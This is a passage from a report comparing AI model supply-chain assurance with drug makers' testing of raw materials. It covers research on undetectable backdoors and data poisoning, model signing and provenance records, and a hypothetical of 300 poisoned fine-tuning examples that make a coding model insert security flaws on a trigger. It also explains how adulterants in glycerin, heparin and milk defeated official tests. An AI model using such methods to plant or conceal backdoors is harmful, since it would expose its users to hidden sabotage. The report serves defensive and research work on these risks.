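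The results are different when the defender's computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. If indistinguishability obfuscation and some related cryptography are possible, no efficient defence exists for the class of all moderately sized logic circuits. For decision trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running one tree.

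This guarantee depends on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender would have no basis for telling which was the original. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them. The defence also checks each input while the model is in use, so an organization would have to run it after accepting the model.

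### Backdoors that come from training data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) concerns planters who work only through the labels of training examples. Such a planter labels the examples according to a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. The model has to learn the rule from these examples, so the planter cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain an equally accurate copy of any rule the planter does install. For example, if the planter's model misses 5% of triggers and reacts to 1% of other inputs, the defender's copy would be wrong about 3% of the time on a test set that is half triggers.

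Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. In one rule, the key was a single secret position in the input, and the planter's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. The other rule was an instance of a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, and neither the planter nor the defender did better than chance. Backdoors from earlier research, triggered by sentence structure, writing style or word statistics, showed the same link between planting and reconstruction.

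The defender must already have examples of triggers. Kaneko expects these to come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from analysis after an incident. Someone inspecting a new download usually has neither. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The result is most useful after an attack, when an organization has collected some triggers and wants a filter that also blocks new ones.

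### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that neutralize backdoors without detecting them, much as people wash their hands without knowing whether they carry germs. It illustrates the idea with a faulty program for addition and subtraction. Suppose the program works with the numbers 0 to 99, starting again at 0 after 99, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 47, and asks for 20 + 47 and 30 − 47. The program returns 67 and 83, then adds them to get 50. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so after enough repetitions with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right. The program never receives the original question, which an attacker might have chosen.

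The paper proves that similar methods work against malicious models when the task has a suitable structure. The defender can recover a whole clean model if the task is close to certain simple rules, such as shallow decision trees. For tasks close to a linear formula or a polynomial, the defender can get a clean answer for any one input. In the linear case, this needs no new training data, but the basic method magnifies errors. With 1,000 input variables, an answer reliable to within 1 unit requires a model already accurate to within 0.00005 units on most inputs.

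These methods need only the model's answers and assume nothing about how an attacker built the model. A recipient can check that the model is accurate enough, but has to know that the task has the right structure. Tasks such as writing software or answering questions have no obvious structure of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence for real models.

The 2022 paper considers two remedies that are easier to apply. Averaging a classifier's answers over noisy versions of an input neutralizes triggers much smaller than the noise, but a planter who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Further training removed most of the backdoors in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, but it is not guaranteed to work, because any network can be rewritten so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training leaves its weights unchanged. A recipient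 would probably notice that the training had no effect, but would still have the backdoor.

### How far the theorems reach models in use

None of the theorems about inspectors who have the weights covers an ordinary open-weight language model. They apply to networks with one random hidden layer, obfuscated networks, image classifiers, and deep networks with a fixed random first layer. Most also describe what happens as networks grow without limit, so they do not give the inspector's advantage for a model of a particular size.

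The hardness assumptions remain unproved. The one behind the cosine-network theorem concerns arbitrary lattices, and recent advances in attacking lattice cryptography do not undermine it. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, the new quantum attack works on lattices with special algebraic structure, and Anthropic found no better attacks on unstructured ones.

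The planter's control over the weights matters more. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, observes that the undetectability proofs assume an adversary who constructs the weights. An attacker who can only slip bad examples into another developer's training data lacks that control, and one who uses ordinary fine-tuning does not exercise it. The proofs leave open whether backdoors planted in these ways can be detected. Khilar could read trigger words from the weights of small fine-tuned models, until the attacker trained the model to defeat the method. An uploader to a public repository has full control of the weights and can either construct them or use ordinary fine-tuning, and a recipient cannot tell from the download which method the uploader used.

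## How drug makers accept raw materials, and how the system has failed

A drug maker buys most of its raw materials from other companies and, like someone who downloads a model, seldom sees how the supplier made them. The law therefore sets out what it must do before using them. The US rule, 21 CFR 211.84, dates from 1978, and eCFR's *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures* gives its current text. The main European text is the European Commission's *EU Guidelines for Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products* (2014), which covers sampling in Annex 8, *Sampling of starting and packaging materials*. ICH Q7 is an international guideline for companies that make active ingredients. The FDA, the US drug regulator, publishes it as guidance without legal force.

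### From delivery to release

The drug rules follow the usual steps of incoming inspection. Under the US rule, the manufacturer's quality control unit decides when to release a lot from quarantine. The EU guide accepts physical or administrative quarantine, so a block in the stock system can replace a locked room. Staff check the containers for damage and broken seals, and compare the delivery note with the order, the supplier's labels and their own list of approved manufacturers. If a delivery contains several batches, they have to sample, test and release each one separately.

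The US rule then requires representative samples from each shipment of each lot. The number of containers to open depends on how much the material varies, the confidence and precision the manufacturer wants, the supplier's past quality, and how much material the laboratory needs. The rule doesn't prescribe a table or a number, but it has strict requirements for handling samples. Staff have to open and reseal containers without contaminating the contents, and label each sample with the material, lot, container, date and sampler's name. When they need material from the top, middle and bottom of a container, they may not blend the portions for testing, since blending would hide any differences between them.

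The written specification lists the properties the material must have and the limits for each. The quality unit may release a lot that meets the specification and must reject one that doesn't.

Testing every lot in full is expensive, so all three texts let the manufacturer take most results from the supplier's certificate of analysis. The US rule still requires the manufacturer to run at least one specific identity test itself and to establish that the supplier's analyses are reliable by validating them "at appropriate intervals". ICH Q7 asks for complete analyses of at least three batches before the manufacturer reduces its own testing. After that, the manufacturer runs a full analysis from time to time and compares the results with the certificate. If the two disagree, the EU guide requires the manufacturer to investigate and to stop accepting that supplier's certificates until it has taken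 the necessary measures.

As under the military switching rules, a supplier with a good record gets lighter inspection, but three batches are a short record. A supplier with one bad batch in five would pass three full analyses in a row about half the time, so the manufacturer relies heavily on later checks and on what else it knows about the supplier.

The identity test confirms only that the material is what its label says. Manufacturers have to do it themselves because the supplier tests a batch before shipping it, and an accurate certificate can still arrive with the wrong drum. Under ICH Q7, manufacturers can skip the test for some materials, including hazardous or highly toxic ones, if they have a certificate from the material's maker, check the labels and batch numbers, and record why they did no test.

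### Why the EU rule covers every container

*Sampling of starting and packaging materials* normally requires a manufacturer to sample every container and test the identity of each sample. A representative sample is enough to check the quality of a batch, because a batch that is too weak or impure is usually so in every drum, and a few samples will show it. A wrong label, however, can affect a single drum, and an inspector who opens eight drums out of 50 has only a 16% chance of finding that drum.

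A manufacturer may sample fewer containers if it has a validated procedure which ensures that no container has a wrong label. The evidence for such a procedure mainly covers the supplier's understanding of the drug industry's requirements, its quality system, its manufacturing process, and the medicines the material will go into. Under the annex, a procedure might be acceptable when the material comes from a plant that makes only one product, because a mix-up is unlikely there. It might also be acceptable when the material comes directly from the manufacturer, or in the manufacturer's sealed container, and there is a history of reliability and regular audits. The annex lists two cases where validation is improbable: ingredients of injected medicines, and material from brokers when the original source is unknown or unaudited.

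Canada also requires a sample from each container of every starting material for human medicines, according to *Must each container of a starting material be sampled for identification?* Some manufacturers consider this excessive. EBE, a European industry group, argues in a 2019 position paper on biological drug substances that a representative sample can confirm identity without the risks of sampling every container.

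Drug makers can run fewer full identity tests if they also check every container with a quicker test. The European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice* describes this compromise for injected medicines. The manufacturer runs the official identity test on a blend of samples from across the batch and checks every container with near-infrared light, which identifies a material by the wavelengths it absorbs. The agency accepts this only if the manufacturer has validated the near-infrared method.

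### What a certificate of analysis contains

A certificate of analysis is a supplier's or laboratory's signed record of the tests on one batch. WHO's *Model certificate of analysis* (2018), from the World Health Organization, gives a blank form and lists the information that belongs in it:

- the laboratory's name and address, a certificate number, and page numbers that reveal a missing page
- the name and address of whoever requested the analysis, and a contact person
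- the sample's registration number, the date it arrived and the quantity
- the product's name, its strength or grade, and its packaging
- the batch number, the expiry or retest date, and the date of manufacture if available
- the name and address of the original manufacturer, and of any repacker or trader
- for each test, the method, the acceptance limits, the result (as a number where possible) and whether it complies
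- any results that came from a subcontractor, marked as such
- comments that a reader needs to interpret the results
- a conclusion on whether the sample meets the specification
- the date and the signature of the head of the laboratory or another authorized person

The laboratory may add a photograph, an estimate of measurement uncertainty or the required transport conditions. It should refer to the sampling plan if the plan affects how far the results apply.

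Much of the form connects the results to a particular batch and to the person responsible for them. This becomes difficult when material is resold. If a trader issues a new certificate, WHO and ICH Q7 guidance both say that it should name the original manufacturer and the laboratory that did the tests, with a copy of the manufacturer's certificate attached. Without that copy, the buyer can't tell whether the trader tested anything or only retyped somebody else's figures.

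### Suppliers, methods and reserve samples

A certificate is only as reliable as the company that issues it, so drug makers also have to approve their suppliers. The EU guide advises them to buy directly from the manufacturer where possible, and to put the requirements for production, testing, labelling and complaints into a written agreement. For active ingredients, they have to trace the supply chain and audit manufacturers and distributors, either themselves or through a contractor. For other ingredients, called excipients, the level of control depends on a risk assessment. Excipients include the syrupy liquids that caused most of the poisonings described below.

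An audit is a visit to the supplier's plant by people with experience of that kind of manufacturing. EMA expects the report to name the auditors and their employer, give the dates, and justify the time they spent on site. It should list the products, stages of manufacture and buildings they examined, the activities they didn't cover, and any area they were not allowed to enter. The auditors grade each deficiency, review the supplier's response, and recommend whether to approve the site and when to go back. The person responsible for releasing the medicine may do so only if they know the recommendation was positive. In the United States, government inspectors can also examine records of supplier qualification, according to the FDA's answers to manufacturers' questions.

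Approval applies to a particular way of making the material, so under ICH Q7, suppliers of active ingredients should tell their customers about process changes that can affect quality. A manufacturer changing its source of a critical raw material has to evaluate the change formally and examine the first batches made after it. Brokers and repackers should give the customer the original manufacturer's name and batch number, and keep both on record with the manufacturer's certificates and the transport records.

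ICH Q7 requires laboratories to validate any test method that is not in a pharmacopoeia (an official book of drug standards) or another recognized reference. To validate a method, a laboratory shows by experiment that it measures the right thing accurately enough for its purpose. Laboratories must also verify that standard methods work under actual conditions of use. The FDA had to modify the official test for contaminants in glycerin in some of its own analyses, because products sold as glycerin can vary in composition. Laboratories also need reference standards, which are samples of established identity and purity, to compare with the material under test.

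Under ICH Q7, the manufacturer also normally draws up an impurity profile for each active ingredient, listing the identified and unidentified impurities in a typical batch and the range of each. It compares later batches with this profile to detect changes in the raw materials or the process. The comparison can reveal an unfamiliar impurity before anyone has identified it.

Some faults are discovered only after release, so manufacturers also keep reserve samples. For an active ingredient with an expiry date, ICH Q7 requires them to keep enough for two full analyses until one year after that date or three years after distribution, whichever is later. Investigators can then run tests that didn't exist when the batch was released. For finished medicines, the EU also requires retention samples, which are complete packs that show what a batch looked like. GMP Publishing reports that, under rules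 that took effect on 24 September 2026, manufacturers may keep photographs or digital records instead if storing a physical pack is not reasonably feasible and the authority agrees.

### Diethylene glycol: the test that manufacturers skipped

Diethylene glycol is a syrupy industrial solvent that causes kidney failure. It looks like glycerin and propylene glycol, which drug makers use in liquid medicines, but costs less. EMA counts at least 30 incidents in the last 90 years in which diethylene glycol or the related ethylene glycol contaminated such ingredients. Some incidents began with a mix-up involving industrial-grade material, and others with deliberate substitution.

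The first of these disasters happened in 1937, when an American company used diethylene glycol as the solvent for sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, without finding out whether it was safe. According to FDA's *Testing of Glycerin, Propylene Glycol, Maltitol Solution, Hydrogenated Starch Hydrolysate, Sorbitol Solution* (2023), 107 people died, many of them children. This failure differed from the later ones because the company chose diethylene glycol deliberately, so an identity test would only have confirmed that it had received what it ordered. The deaths led to a law that required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it.

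In later cases the manufacturers did not know they were using diethylene glycol. In Haiti, contaminated glycerin in a locally made paracetamol syrup killed at least 80 people in 1995 and 1996, most of them children. Similar poisonings in Argentina, Bangladesh, India and Nigeria between 1990 and 1998 killed hundreds of children. In 2006, dozens of people in Panama died after taking a cough medicine that a government laboratory had made with supposed glycerin from China. The material had passed through trading companies in Beijing and Barcelona, none of which had tested it.

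The FDA found in case after case that the medicine makers hadn't done full identity testing on the glycerin and had relied on their supplier's certificate. That certificate was often a copy on a distributor's letterhead and didn't show where the glycerin came from. Some glycerin had changed hands several times between manufacture and use.

One of the official tests was also easy to misinterpret. The US standard for glycerin has an infrared test, which identifies glycerin by the light it absorbs, and a gas chromatography test, which separates a sample into its components and measures each one. The infrared test can confirm that glycerin is present but isn't suitable for detecting diethylene glycol, so a laboratory that ran only this test could pass a drum of poisonous material. Gas chromatography can measure diethylene glycol down to the safety limit of 0.10%.

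Under 21 CFR 211.84, a buyer can accept purity results from an approved supplier's certificate but has to test identity itself. In 2009 the US Pharmacopeia, which sets the official standards, made the diethylene glycol limit part of the identity test for glycerin, so buyers could no longer rely on the supplier's test for it.

Manufacturers elsewhere went on using untested material. In 2022 and 2023, contaminated medicines in at least seven countries were associated with more than 300 deaths, mostly of children under five. Gambia and Indonesia were among the worst affected. This time the adulterated ingredient appears to have been propylene glycol rather than glycerin, according to a later FDA presentation. Manufacturers had again relied on certificates that didn't show the material's history. In one case, a careful look at the label and certificate alone could have raised suspicion that the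 drum contained something else.

In May 2023, the FDA responded by recommending that manufacturers test samples from every container of every lot of these ingredients. It had found that contamination varied widely between containers, which also makes blended samples risky. If one drum in ten contains 0.8% diethylene glycol and the rest contain none, an equal blend of all ten contains 0.08% and passes, although the contaminated drum has eight times the permitted amount. The agency also advised manufacturers to know who originally made each ingredient and who repacked or distributed it afterward.

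A cough syrup called Coldrif caused another outbreak in India in 2025. Chiang Rai Times' *Toxic Cough Syrup Has Now Killed 20 Children in India* (2025) put the toll at 20 in mid-October. By November 2026 the toll in the state of Madhya Pradesh was 26, according to Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (2026). A government laboratory measured 48.6% diethylene glycol in one batch, nearly 500 times the limit. Almost any test for the substance would have detected it. After the deaths, India's drug controller reported that inspectors had found manufacturers who didn't test every batch of raw materials before use.

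Criminal cases are still in progress. Pahwa (2026), in *Coldriff Cough Syrup Deaths*, reports that a court granted bail to a medical sales representative and to the registered owner of a firm that supplied diethylene glycol. Goyal and Raju (2026), in *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability*, investigated three syrup makers and found delayed accountability, legal loopholes and regulatory failures. In June 2026 the government ended an exemption that had allowed looser sales rules for syrups in villages with fewer than 1,000 residents, according to Outlook India's *Govt Ends Special Exemption For Cough Syrups. What It Means*. Deccan Chronicle's *Cough Syrups To Be Available Only With Doctor's Prescription* (2026) describes the same change as a prescription requirement. The change may reduce the number of children who take a bad syrup, but it doesn't make manufacturers test the solvent.

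### Heparin and melamine: tests that missed the adulterant

Heparin is a blood thinner that manufacturers extract from pig intestines, much of it in China. Starting in late 2007, patients in the United States, many of them on dialysis, had sudden allergic-type reactions and dangerous drops in blood pressure after receiving it. Baxter, one of the main suppliers, began a recall in January 2008. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths after such reactions, but it couldn't establish that heparin had caused each one.

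The adulterant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. Somebody had made it by adding sulfate groups to ordinary chondroitin sulfate, a cheap substance from animal cartilage. The added groups gave it some of heparin's effect on blood. The official test of heparin's strength measured how well a sample stopped sheep plasma from clotting, and the adulterant added to the measured strength. A manufacturer could do every required test and still accept the material. Opening more containers wouldn't have helped, because the test would have missed the adulterant in each one.

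Two other methods could tell the substances apart. Nuclear magnetic resonance shows the structure of molecules by their response to a magnetic field. Capillary electrophoresis separates molecules by how fast they move through a thin tube under a voltage. The FDA published procedures for both in March 2008, and the US Pharmacopeia made them official in June. In October 2009, the Pharmacopeia also replaced the sheep plasma test with a more specific one.

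An impurity profile might have given an earlier warning, since the adulterated batches contained a large amount of a foreign substance. But ICH Q7 says that such profiles are normally unnecessary for active ingredients from animal tissue, such as heparin. Natural materials vary from batch to batch, so a normal profile is harder to define.

The melamine scandal in China involved a similar weakness in a food test. Dealers watered down milk, which lowered its protein content, and then added melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, to hide the dilution. Contaminated infant formula caused kidney stones and kidney failure. By the end of 2008, Chinese authorities had counted about 294,000 sick children, more than 50,000 of them hospitalized, and six deaths.

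Buyers did test the milk for protein, but the usual method measures nitrogen. Milk protein is about 16% nitrogen, so the laboratory multiplies the nitrogen by 6.38 to estimate the protein. Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen, so each gram counts as about 4.3 grams of protein. If a dealer adds 100 kilograms of water to a tonne of milk with 3% protein, the diluted milk is 3 kilograms of protein short, and about 700 grams of melamine brings the test result back to 3%.

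This weakness was already public. In March 2007, pet food companies in North America began recalling products that contained melamine, which came from China in ingredients sold as wheat gluten and rice protein. The price of those ingredients also depended on their apparent protein content. Chinese regulators set limits for melamine in dairy products only in October 2008, after the children had fallen ill. Laboratories then had to test for melamine itself, usually by chromatography combined with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their weight. In 2009 the FDA advised drug makers to test ingredients at risk of the same fraud.

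In both cases the official test measured a property that usually accompanied the right substance, an effect on clotting in one and nitrogen content in the other. The methods were public, so anyone who wanted to cheat could look for a cheaper substance with the same property. Such a test can still be good at catching accidental contamination, because an accidental contaminant is unlikely to produce the expected result.

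### How long the changes took

| Problem | Warning | Change in testing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diethylene glycol in glycerin | Deaths in Haiti, 1995–96, and Panama, 2006 | Part of the US identity test in 2009 | About 13 years after Haiti, 3 after Panama |
| Adulterated heparin | US recall, January 2008 | Two structural tests official in June 2008 | 5 months |
| Melamine in milk | Pet food recalls, March 2007 | Chinese limits for melamine in October 2008 | 19 months |

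The heparin tests changed fastest, although chemists first had to identify an unexpected adulterant. Recalls and patients' reactions made the problem urgent, and suitable laboratory methods already existed. With diethylene glycol, the difficulty was getting every manufacturer to test for it. Chemists had known about the poison since 1937, and the deaths in India came 16 years after the US Pharmacopeia added a check for it to the identity test for glycerin.

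Regulators have therefore turned more of their attention to enforcement. *Testing for ethylene glycol, diethylene glycol and methanol* reports that FDA warning letters have cited inadequate testing of starting materials much more often since 2023. This may reflect closer scrutiny as well as worse practice. The EU's medicines agency has also made clear that manufacturers should always test identity on receipt, and should always test for diethylene glycol in ingredients at risk of it, according to *Reduced Testing a Matter of GMP or Specification?*

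New tests also differ in what they can find. A test for melamine detects only melamine, so a dealer could evade it by switching to another nitrogen-rich chemical. Nuclear magnetic resonance shows much of what a sample contains, so it can reveal some adulterants that nobody has thought to look for. But an analyst still has to know what pure heparin looks like to recognize that a sample is different.

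The rules for accepting raw materials assume that the buyer can write a specification for the material, including what it must not contain, and has a validated method for testing whether a sample meets it. They also assume that the buyer can trace the batch to its maker, so that a certificate or an earlier test applies to the material received. The heparin buyers had a specification and an official test, but the test couldn't distinguish the drug from its imitation. Many of the syrup makers could have used a test that worked, but they bought material of unknown origin and relied on a certificate instead.

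## What the documents supplied with a model establish

A certificate of analysis puts a batch's identity, its test results and a responsible person's signature on one form. A model's supplier may spread similar information across a file hash, a digital signature, a record of how the model was built, a bill of materials, a model card and an outside evaluation report. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes three kinds of claim these documents can contain. Integrity claims tie a model to a hash, provenance claims describe the process and inputs that produced it, and property claims state a characteristic such as a test score. Before relying on any claim, the recipient has to decide whether to trust the person or organization that made it.

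### Hashes and signatures

A recipient can check a download against a published hash, but the hash alone doesn't show who published it. An attacker who can replace a file in a repository may also be able to replace the hash listed beside it, so the recipient should get the hash from a source outside the repository.

A digital signature links the hashes to an identity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a format for models called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works with several kinds of key, but the foundation recommends Sigstore, a set of signing tools and services. With Sigstore, signing takes five steps:

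1. The signing program computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. The signer logs in to an existing online account. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties this account to a temporary key, so the signer has no permanent key that somebody could steal.
4. The program signs the manifest with the temporary key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
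5. The program saves the manifest, signature and certificate in a separate file and leaves the model unchanged.

The recipient then runs one command, giving the model folder, the signature file and the identity they expect. The program checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. Verification fails if any listed file differs.

The recipient has to know in advance which identity should have signed the model. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, notes in the foundation's interview *Signing the Future* (2026) that several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that a name proves little. The owner of any of these accounts could produce a valid signature under their own identity.

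A valid signature shows that nobody altered the files between signing and verification. Google (2025) adds the condition that the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised". CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. Even signing as soon as training ends may be too late, because an insider could also alter the model during training. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by tampering with a checkpoint, a saved copy from which training resumes.

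The signature may also come from a distributor rather than the model's developer. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows the company's "Signed" badge on a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so its signature on Llama 3.1 is more like a trader's certificate than a manufacturer's.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Kaggle, a repository owned by Google, has tried automatic signing, and OpenSSF reports that access controls there limit who can sign for an organization. But in July 2026 Maruseac said that other repositories, the main AI software frameworks and popular download tools still needed to adopt signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that organizations still had to set up signature checks on downloads by hand. The developer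 of *modelvet*, a tool for checking downloads, calls signing "essentially unadopted" on Hugging Face, though this is one person's assessment, not a count. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included Hugging Face, found that registries get more signatures when they make signing compulsory.

### Compressed copies

A developer may sign the original weights, but most people who run models on their own computers use a compressed copy, often made by a volunteer. Liu and Tsai (2026) asked in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get an identical file. If so, a matching hash would show that the volunteer had added nothing. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has reached this standard for more than 96% of its software packages. Of 198 popular GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, none recorded enough information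 to meet it, although the original weights and other inputs were available for up to 148.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. They succeeded with one using only the published information, and with seven after supplying two missing details. One detail was how precisely the publisher had stored each part of the model. The other was a setting for whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is enough to change some of the compressed weights. Fixing this setting had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested, so publishers could make many more files reproducible with little drawback.

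A volunteer could sign the compressed file instead, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest volunteer's signature on a backdoored copy would be just as valid. Rebuilding the whole file would expose the change, while checking random blocks is much less reliable. If an attacker altered 100 blocks out of a million, the recipient would have to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Rebuilding also can't reveal a fault in the original weights, because honest compression would reproduce it.

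### Records of how a model was made

Software developers often record how they built a program in a format called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record covers the identity of the build system, its instructions and settings, and hashes of the components it used. Wiz's *What is the SLSA Framework?* explains that at the first level an attacker can alter the record undetected. At the second level, the build system signs it. The recipient checks this signature, confirms that the hash in the record matches the download, and compares the source and build system with the ones they expected.

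A similar record for a model would include the training code, the data, the base model and the settings. Google (2023) proposed applying SLSA to models, but in July 2026 Maruseac still described signed provenance for every model and dataset as a goal that might take a few years. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that no efficient cryptographic method ties signed statements about training data to the models derived from it. Most recipients also cannot check a training record by repeating the training, because training a large model costs too much.

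### Bills of materials and model cards

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for AI information such as training datasets and limitations. Sharif notes in a draft internet standard that these formats document a model's ancestry but provide no cryptographic verification. A supplier can sign the list, but the signature shows only who issued it. The recipient can look up the named components, but usually can't confirm that the maker used them or that the list is complete.

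Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool to make bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool collected whatever it could find in each repository and scored the result for completeness. The average score was 54.3 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Every bill had a name, a version and a serial number, but far fewer had information that would help someone judge the model:

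| Information | Share of bills that included it |
|---|---|
| Training datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The last figure probably reflects the tool more than the suppliers. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular model cards and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. But popular models may have better cards than most. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.9 million Hugging Face models and found that 7.1% declared their training datasets in the repository's data fields and 29.6% declared a base model. A dataset's name identifies the data only loosely unless the supplier gives a version or a hash.

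The model card is the nearest thing to a certificate of analysis, because it often reports test results. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards on Hugging Face. Over 90% described the model's design, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed, but several safety-related topics appeared in fewer than half. The uploader chooses which tests to report. If the card is in the signed folder, the signature links the text to the signer but doesn't show that the results are correct. The recipient has to repeat the tests to check them.

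### Outside evaluation reports

An outside evaluation removes the supplier's control over the results. Under CoSAI's scheme, an evaluator could sign a property claim stating that a model with a particular hash achieved a particular score. A recipient would verify the signature and compare the hash with that of their own copy. The current signing format allows only one statement per file, so a model with a long history could need dozens of files. OpenSSF is working on a format that combines them.

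Until such claims are common, recipients have to check which files the evaluator tested. A report that gives only a model's name may refer to an earlier version, and a report on the original weights doesn't cover a compressed copy. The choice of tests also matters. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an article from the security company Semgrep, warns that developers can easily fine-tune a model to pass benchmarks.

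### Comparison with a certificate of analysis

The table compares these documents with the main fields of a certificate, using glycerin as the example. The last column shows what a supplier could enter for a claim that the model has no hidden behaviour.

| Field | Glycerin | Model documents | "No hidden behaviour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch identity | Batch number | Hashes in a signed manifest | The same hashes |
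| Specification | US Pharmacopeia standard | None in general use; a buyer can write one | No agreed specification |
| Test method | Gas chromatography for diethylene glycol | Benchmarks in the model card or outside report | No validated general method |
| Limit | At most 0.10% diethylene glycol | Seldom stated | None |
| Result | Measured percentage | Benchmark scores | At most, the result of a particular scan |
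| Signatory | Head of the laboratory | Whoever signed the files, often not the tester | Nobody with a general test to vouch for |

A signed manifest establishes identity better than a batch number does, because someone can put a genuine label on the wrong drum but can't make a different file match a published hash. The manifest's signature only partly fills the signatory field, because a laboratory head takes responsibility for the results, while the signature on a model usually covers only the files.

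The specification is harder to supply. For glycerin, it sets a limit on a named poison, but for a model it would have to define which behaviours are unacceptable and on which inputs. Buyers may also disagree about what counts as a fault. Semgrep observes that "one user's model poisoning is another's alignment problem", and gives the example of models trained to refuse requests about hacking. A buyer can list forbidden behaviours for a particular use, such as sending customer data to an outside address, but not everything that somebody might plant.

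There is no validated method for detecting backdoors, for a related reason. A laboratory can validate a test for diethylene glycol by adding known amounts to pure glycerin and checking the measurements, because the contaminant is the same substance whoever adds it. Researchers can similarly plant backdoors in clean models and count how many a scanner finds, but an attacker can design a new kind of backdoor after seeing the test. A good result therefore applies to the kinds of backdoor the researchers planted and may not extend to others.

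### A valid signature on a backdoored model

Suppose a software company fine-tunes a public base model to write code, using 50,000 training examples bought from a contractor. One of the contractor's employees has altered 300 of them so that the model inserts a security flaw whenever a request mentions a certain bank. The company doesn't know this and publishes the model with a full set of documents.

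The model has a backdoor, but all the documents supplied with it are accurate. A customer downloads the model and finds that the hashes match and that the signature belongs to the company. The provenance record correctly lists the base model, the settings and the hash of the training data. The bill of materials names the contractor's dataset. According to the model card, 97% of the code in the company's tests was free of known security flaws. That figure is correct because none of the test prompts mentioned the bank, so they did not trigger the backdoor. An outside laboratory repeats the tests and gets the same result.

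If the company had planted the backdoor itself, the customer could receive the same documents. SLSA's draft list of threats includes a producer who deliberately harms its customers, and that producer's signature would still be genuine.

Both situations have parallels in ordinary software. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a computer vision package. The first malicious versions came through the project's own release process and had valid attestations. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) describes the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which backdoored files went undetected for months, partly because they had a valid digital signature.

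The documents are more useful once somebody discovers the fault. Attackers uploaded the later malicious versions of Ultralytics with a stolen password-like token. Those versions had no attestations, which helped investigators separate them from the earlier ones. In the bank example, the model's hash would identify every exact copy, and the dataset's hash could help find other models trained on the same examples. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is to trust its author less in future, which would do little to deter an anonymous uploader.

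### Certifying the training data

The fault in this example came from the training data, and checking a sample of that data before use might have caught it. A random sample of 500 of the 50,000 examples would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 300 altered ones, though the inspector would still have to recognize it. With the same 300 in a dataset of 50 million, the chance would be about 0.3%. This drop matters because, according to Semgrep, research by Anthropic shows that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor is small and doesn't grow with the size of the model.

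Better screening doesn't fully solve the problem, because harmful data may look harmless. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) found that, in small models, poisoned data that has little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once the trainer adds clean, contrasting data.

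A dataset that seemed harmless when a laboratory tested it alone could become harmful when mixed with another, so separate certificates for two datasets would not cover a model trained on both. Clean data also can't rule out a backdoor that somebody adds by editing the finished weights or hides through the random numbers used in training. Data checks can still remove known poisoned data and make an attack harder, but the finished model needs its own inspection.

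### Who could certify a model

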